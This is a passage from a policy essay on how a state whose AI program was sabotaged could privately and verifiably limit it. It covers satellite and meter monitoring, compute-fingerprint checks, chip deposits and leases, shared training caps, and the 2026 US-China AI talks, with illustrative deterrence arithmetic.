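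| Deposits and foreclosure guarantees | That the Target has given something up | That chips have gone, but not why | Costly or slow |
| A public limit on both states | The agreed terms and any inspection results | The limit, but not the pressure behind it | A public penalty as well |

### Watching from outside

A rival can use satellites, power data and spies to check a quiet concession without asking permission or exposing the cover story. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that under some nuclear treaties, Washington and Moscow tracked each other's ready-to-use weapons using only satellites and, presumably, spies. That precedent may not fully apply to an AI program, because those treaties specified what to count and missile silos don't move.

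AI is harder to watch. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold argues that MAIM depends on rivals seeing each other's progress much more clearly than they can. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest to observe, but new algorithms and more efficient use of data may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. A Target could therefore give up half its chips, double the efficiency of its training, and lose no training capacity overall.

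Arnold added that a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies could report it, and that development might spread across many laboratories and sites. He thought American laboratories' lax security made them easier for China to watch than Chinese laboratories were for the United States, though he saw some signs that this was changing.

Spying can also make matters worse. An agent sent to check whether a program has stopped could also steal its methods, and the Target may not believe that he came only to check. As AI Frontiers points out, a government that fears sabotage has a reason to spread false information that understates its progress. An announcement that the program was too large and badly designed could be part of such a campaign. The Coercer therefore cannot treat the "technical review" as evidence until it has checked.

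Mistakes are dangerous in both directions. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. A Coercer that made this mistake after a quiet concession would punish a Target that had kept its word. The resuming condition can include this possibility. Let f be the chance that the Coercer wrongly punishes a Target that has stayed stopped. The Target will suffer that risk anyway, so only the difference between d and f discourages a restart. It resumes if

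G > (d − f)·S + b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites and power data have a 20 percent chance of revealing a restart, spies 15 percent and suppliers' records 10 percent. If the three work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39 percent. With S at 100 and no false alarms, the expected penalty is 39, just short of the 40 needed to deter the Target in the earlier example. A 10 percent chance of a false alarm lowers it to 29. It could be lower still, because a Target that hides a program well will probably hide it from all three.

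The Target can make this kind of monitoring easier without letting anyone in. Under the 1991 START treaty, each superpower could ask the other to display certain mobile launchers and bombers in the open, where satellites could see them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), recommends "cooperative technical means" for verification after that treaty. Patton and Podvig (2025) use the phrase "demonstrative verification" in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

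A Target that wants to prove a cutback it never promised could take down a transmission line to an idle data center, or remove the cooling units from the roof and leave them outside. To the public, this would look like a government saving money on a building it no longer needed, while the Coercer would see that the site could not run at full power and would take weeks or months to restore. But the demonstration covers only one building, and the chips that used to be inside could be anywhere.

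### Telling someone in confidence

To cover the chips as well, the Target has to report information outsiders cannot see. It might privately give the Coercer a list of its large sites and regular readings from their power meters. The Coercer could then complain in private about a specific breach, as Washington did to Taiwan in 1978.

Meter readings would also protect the Target. If power use rose because a hospital system had moved onto the site, the Target could say so before the Coercer drew the wrong conclusion. Suppose the readings raise the first detection chance from 20 to 35 percent and cut the chance of a false alarm from 10 to 2 percent:

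| | d | f | Expected penalty for resuming | Gain from resuming | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside monitoring only | 0.39 | 0.10 | 29 | 40 | Resume |
| With private meter readings | 0.50 | 0.02 | 48 | 40 | Stay stopped |

Nearly half of the improvement comes from avoiding false alarms. A Target that has really stopped therefore has its own reason to disclose, as long as the disclosure stays private.

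The rival may be the wrong recipient, though, because it has probably already sabotaged the program. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson argue that some information about whether states are keeping international rules is too sensitive to spread, because others would change their behavior in harmful ways once they had it. An international organization that can keep secrets may therefore achieve more than one that publishes everything, although scholars usually praise these organizations for spreading such information.

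Their examples apply to both parties to a quiet concession. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons program. American officials recognized that publicity would help other countries stop and punish Pakistan, but they kept the information secret. Publishing intelligence usually shows the other side how to avoid detection next time. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, a CIA memo complained that the Soviets now knew "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future." A Coercer that detects a secret restart faces the same choice, and must also worry that people will ask why it was watching so closely.

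A Target may be able to prove that it has stopped, but only with documents that reveal how its best models work or where its network is vulnerable. Canada was in a similar position in a 1998 trade dispute, when Brazil accused it of unfairly subsidizing its aircraft industry. Canada had a great deal of information that might have cleared it but withheld much of it.

A trusted body could pass information between the Coercer and the Target. The Coercer would give it the satellite images or the spy's report, and the body would ask the Target about the site without saying who had raised the matter. The Target would give it the meter readings, and the body would tell the Coercer only whether they were within the limit. Nobody would have to mention sabotage, and the Coercer would need no special standing to pass on a concern.

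This arrangement has two drawbacks. Carnegie and Carson think secrecy gives states with good intelligence extra influence over such a body, because those states choose what to share with it. A Coercer could report every suspicious site in the Target's country and none in its own. The second drawback is that AI has no counterpart to the IAEA. Governments would have to create one or ask a neutral country to do the job, and either would attract attention.

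A modest verification body might be enough at first. Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre found only a partial relationship in past arms control between how dangerous a weapon was and how strictly states checked it. AMC Insights (2026) concludes that regulating AI by capability is most feasible with low-intensity checks that rely on many compliance mechanisms rather than intrusive ones. Several routine reports would probably also be easier to keep out of the press than one intrusive inspection.

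### Checking what the chips have done

Meter readings cannot distinguish customer service from forbidden training. Technical verification tries to tell them apart without giving inspectors the model.

One way it might work is as follows:

1. Equipment in the data center records short digital fingerprints of the chips' work at random moments.
2. The Target keeps the full records and gives the inspectors only the fingerprints.
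3. The inspectors choose some fingerprints at random.
4. The Target repeats that work on a machine both sides trust, and the inspectors see whether the new fingerprints match.

Sixty random checks would expose at least one false record 95 percent of the time if the Target had falsified 5 percent of its records, but only 45 percent of the time if it had falsified 1 percent. The inspectors would learn little about the rest of the work. But they could check only the chips they knew about, and the checks would be reliable only if the Target had not tampered with the equipment that made the fingerprints.

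Much of this does not exist yet. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes research that measured and reduced how much information leaks during six narrow verification tasks, but says it "remains conjecture" whether the same approach could protect a whole monitoring system from a hostile state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls the tools for checking an AI system's capabilities and tendencies "relatively nascent" and cites an estimate that chips with built-in, adjustable limits might need several more years of development.

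| Task | State of the work by 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding large data centers | Demonstrated with satellite images | Small or disguised sites |
| Checking narrow claims with little disclosure | Demonstrated on six limited tasks | A test against a state that cheats |
| Checking all the work on a site's chips | Proposed | Equipment that both governments trust |
| Chips that enforce a limit themselves | Proposed, perhaps years away | Finished hardware, and a way to deal with older chips |
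| Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Early research | A test that experts on both sides accept |

The last row shows the biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and experts from either country could agree on the readings. Experts don't yet agree in that way on any measurement of an AI model. A quiet concession would therefore be easier to check if it limited chips or buildings than if it banned an AI ability.

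Better equipment may not solve the political problem either. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that shows compliance can also expose weaknesses. To confirm that a training run stayed small, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect and how heavily the Target uses them. The answers would also show where the bottlenecks are. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) criticizes research on new verification technology for focusing almost entirely on the gains in transparency and neglecting this risk.

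Previous sabotage makes the risk much worse, because the Target would be revealing its vulnerable points to the state it suspects of wrecking its last four training runs. The Target might reasonably refuse even if it did not intend to restart.

Daley expects this fear to keep growing. The inspected state restricts access, so the other side remains unsure and asks for more, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. Better AI analysis doesn't solve this, because the same software that detects a forbidden run can extract secrets from harmless-looking data, including data the monitor stored years earlier. Daley's partial remedy is "filterability," which means that inspectors can learn whether the state is complying without learning anything else, and the state can confirm what they collected and kept. For a sabotaged Target, filterability would probably have to be in place before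 any inspection.

### Making a restart costly or impossible

Monitoring raises the chance of detection but doesn't reduce the Target's desire to restart. Patell and Guest consider how to change what a state wants to do or can do. They focus on how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Most of the same difficulties apply to the Target's promise, though it concerns what the Target will build rather than how it will use what it has.

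One difficulty is that the prize may grow much faster than the penalty, which they call the power shift problem. Consider the deposit described earlier, which a third party keeps if the Target restarts. If D is the size of the deposit, and the Target loses it only when someone detects the restart, the Target resumes if

G > d·(S + D) + b

With G at 40, d at 0.3, S at 100 and no public pledge, a deposit of 34 is enough to keep the program stopped. If progress elsewhere convinces the Target that superintelligence is near and G rises to 400, the deposit has to exceed 1,233. Money makes a particularly poor deposit, because a government that expects AI to transform its economy may regard any sum it could put up today as trivial.

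The other difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem, is that leaders change their minds or are replaced. Secrecy makes this more serious, since new leaders cannot honor a private promise they haven't been told about. The missiles had left Turkey before Lyndon Johnson became president, so he had no such promise left to carry out, but an AI limit would have to be kept for years. Patell and Guest recommend continuous diplomacy partly because it renews assurances as people and aims change. For a quiet concession, it would also be how a successor learned what their country had agreed to.

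Some expensive gestures are poor evidence of restraint. An aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it keeps the chance to dominate later, so it will accept at least as large a loss to look harmless. By the same argument, a Target that means to restart next year would willingly pay penalties for canceled contracts if that ended the sabotage now, so the Coercer should give little weight to the size of those penalties.

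Storing chips abroad might work better than depositing money. The Target could lease 50,000 chips to universities in a neutral country under a contract that let the host keep them if the Target broke the private limit. This would combine a deposit with something close to a foreclosure guarantee, because the Target could not use the chips while they were away. Patell and Guest do not propose this arrangement, and it has weaknesses. The chips would lose value as better ones appeared, and someone in the host government would have to know what the contract was for. But a lease would be much easier to explain at home than a foreign inspector, because a government that has decided its program is too large could sensibly rent out the surplus.

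Patell and Guest discuss providing a full foreclosure guarantee by building AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them whatever their operators ask. A Target that had closed its automated AI research could do the equivalent by training its remaining models to refuse such work. This would be a weak guarantee, because the Target would have the models' weights, and anyone with the weights can easily undo that kind of training. Even if the models did refuse, they might help with ordinary science that made the forbidden research easier.

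Outsiders would also have to believe that the known systems obey the limit and that there are no unknown ones. Destroying chips in front of witnesses is fairly good evidence of the first but not of the second, which would require tracking computing hardware across the country.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme cases. Rivals may doubt that AI can deliver decisive power and expect any advantage to be temporary. A commitment then only has to reduce their fear enough, for long enough, to make an attack unattractive. Likewise, a Coercer only has to think the risk of the Target restarting is small enough that another round of sabotage isn't worth the danger of exposure.

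### A limit on both countries

If both governments publicly accept the same limit, the Target's leader can save face because the rival has given something up too. The concession can still be quiet, because the public knows about the limit but not about the sabotage that made the Target willing to accept it. The agreement also gives the Coercer, as a party to it, an ordinary reason to ask for inspections.

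A leader who refuses to cut his program in public may agree if his rival stops too. In the original example, the leader valued the program at 40 and refused because yielding would cost 70 and resisting 50. If the rival also stops, he no longer loses the part of the program's value that came from keeping up with the rival. Suppose this lowers V, the program's value to him, to 25, and seeing both sides sign lowers q, the chance that people blame foreign pressure, from 1 to 0.6. Yielding then costs 43, less than the 50 for resisting, so he signs. Because his promise is public, it also carries the penalty b, which a silent cut lacks.

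In return, the Coercer has to accept limits on its own program. How much they constrain it depends on how advanced the program is. A cap of 100,000 chips per training run would force a Target using 150,000 to cut by a third, but a Coercer using 60,000 would not have to cut anything yet. The shared cap would look fair to most voters, but specialists in the Target's country would notice that their side bore the burden, and some would ask why their government had agreed.

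A leading Coercer would find the bargain much less attractive. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and accept monitoring of them. Both would gain from fewer surprises if neither expected a short lead to last. But a state that thought its lead could become permanent would have little reason to give warning, and no inspection system could make it want restraint. Daley also notes that models can gain new abilities from extra computation after training, so the size threshold would need regular revision.

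The talks on banning nuclear tests show how such negotiations can fail over details. According to Daley, in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers came from political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept, not from seismologists. The two governments also had other disagreements. The treaty they signed that year banned tests everywhere except underground, where checking would have required inspections.

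The same solution would suit AI fairly well. Two governments could limit the construction of very large data centers, which satellites can check, and leave research unrestricted. The Target's leader would not have to explain the presence of inspectors. Unfortunately, the automated AI research that MAIM's proponents fear most could then continue, much as the superpowers went on testing underground.

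Opponents of an agreement can exploit technical doubt about whether cheating would be detected. In the 1960s people knew that a country could in principle muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how well this would work depended on the rock, the digging and other signs of the test. Critics of a complete ban emphasized this possibility, while supporters stressed how difficult and risky such cheating would be. Daley expects a similar fight over AI, in which someone can always describe one more way to hide a training run.

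Joint technical work can start before governments agree on a treaty. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ideas that became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That system now has about 300 sensor stations. AI develops too quickly for that timetable, so Daley proposes short exercises, perhaps unofficial at first, to test what each monitoring method detects and what sensitive information it reveals. The exercises would also give specialists from the two countries a harmless reason to meet.

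### The talks of September and November 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. No published account connects these talks with sabotage, and both governments have many other reasons to talk.

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same things but called the technology "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. CBS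 News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* said that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

Two governments can describe one agreement differently. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts side by side. According to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence," but the Chinese text uses "AI." The difference is trivial, but a Target and a Coercer could use the same freedom to present a shared limit as a safety measure in one capital and an economic measure in the other.

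They also disagree about how much control AI needs and who should provide it. On September 24, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) reported that Trump was resisting curbs. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing would keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

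Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That account mentions no cap on AI development and no inspections. A longer Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump named "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

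On November 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither Xinhua account from the day before mentions military decisions. A week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It is hard to see how either government could check the other's compliance from outside, since a computer and an officer can issue the same order.

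These steps resemble what Fujimoto and Benz call confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. They fall far short of a shared cap on training, but the incident channel could still help with a quiet concession. If the two governments routinely told each other about serious failures and stopped training runs, one more message about a stopped run would look ordinary to the officials who handled it. Nothing suggests that either side designed the channel for this.

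### Whether checks would spoil the cover

Every additional check creates documents and witnesses. A critic of double silence could fairly object that the press would soon learn of any verified concession, so a concession can't be both verified and kept secret enough to save the leader's face.

The usual reply is that governments can know things that their publics do not, as they did about Taiwan's reactor in 1977. How far this works for AI depends partly on how many people know the secret. In the earlier example, the chance that the public would blame foreign pressure was 20 percent, and the leader yielded as long as it stayed below one third. If a leak would make the public certain of that pressure, he would still yield at a leak risk of up to about 17 percent. If each person who knows has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing the secret while it still matters, he can share it with up to 36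 people. At 0.1 percent each, the limit is about 180.

A serious inspection of several data centers could easily involve more than 36 people, counting engineers, interpreters, guards and analysts on both sides. But most of them don't need to know everything. An inspector can count chips without knowing why there is a limit, and a technician can install a power meter for what he believes is a safety program. The small number applies only to those who know about both the limit and the sabotage.

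Secrecy might simplify one of the problems Daley raises. When governments negotiate in public, legislators and commentators can keep raising the standard for adequate verification. In a private arrangement, a few officials decide how much doubt to accept. But some of them will be the security officials who investigated the sabotage, and they have good reason to distrust both the rival and its inspectors.

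A leak about the inspections alone would be less damaging than one about the sabotage, but journalists would want to know why their government had agreed to them. The government could answer more easily if both countries already inspected every large data center on a regular schedule, because a visit to the Target's smaller site would then reveal nothing about its history. No such schedule exists, so the first foreign inspector to arrive at a single, recently shrunken data center would attract the attention the leader had been trying to avoid.
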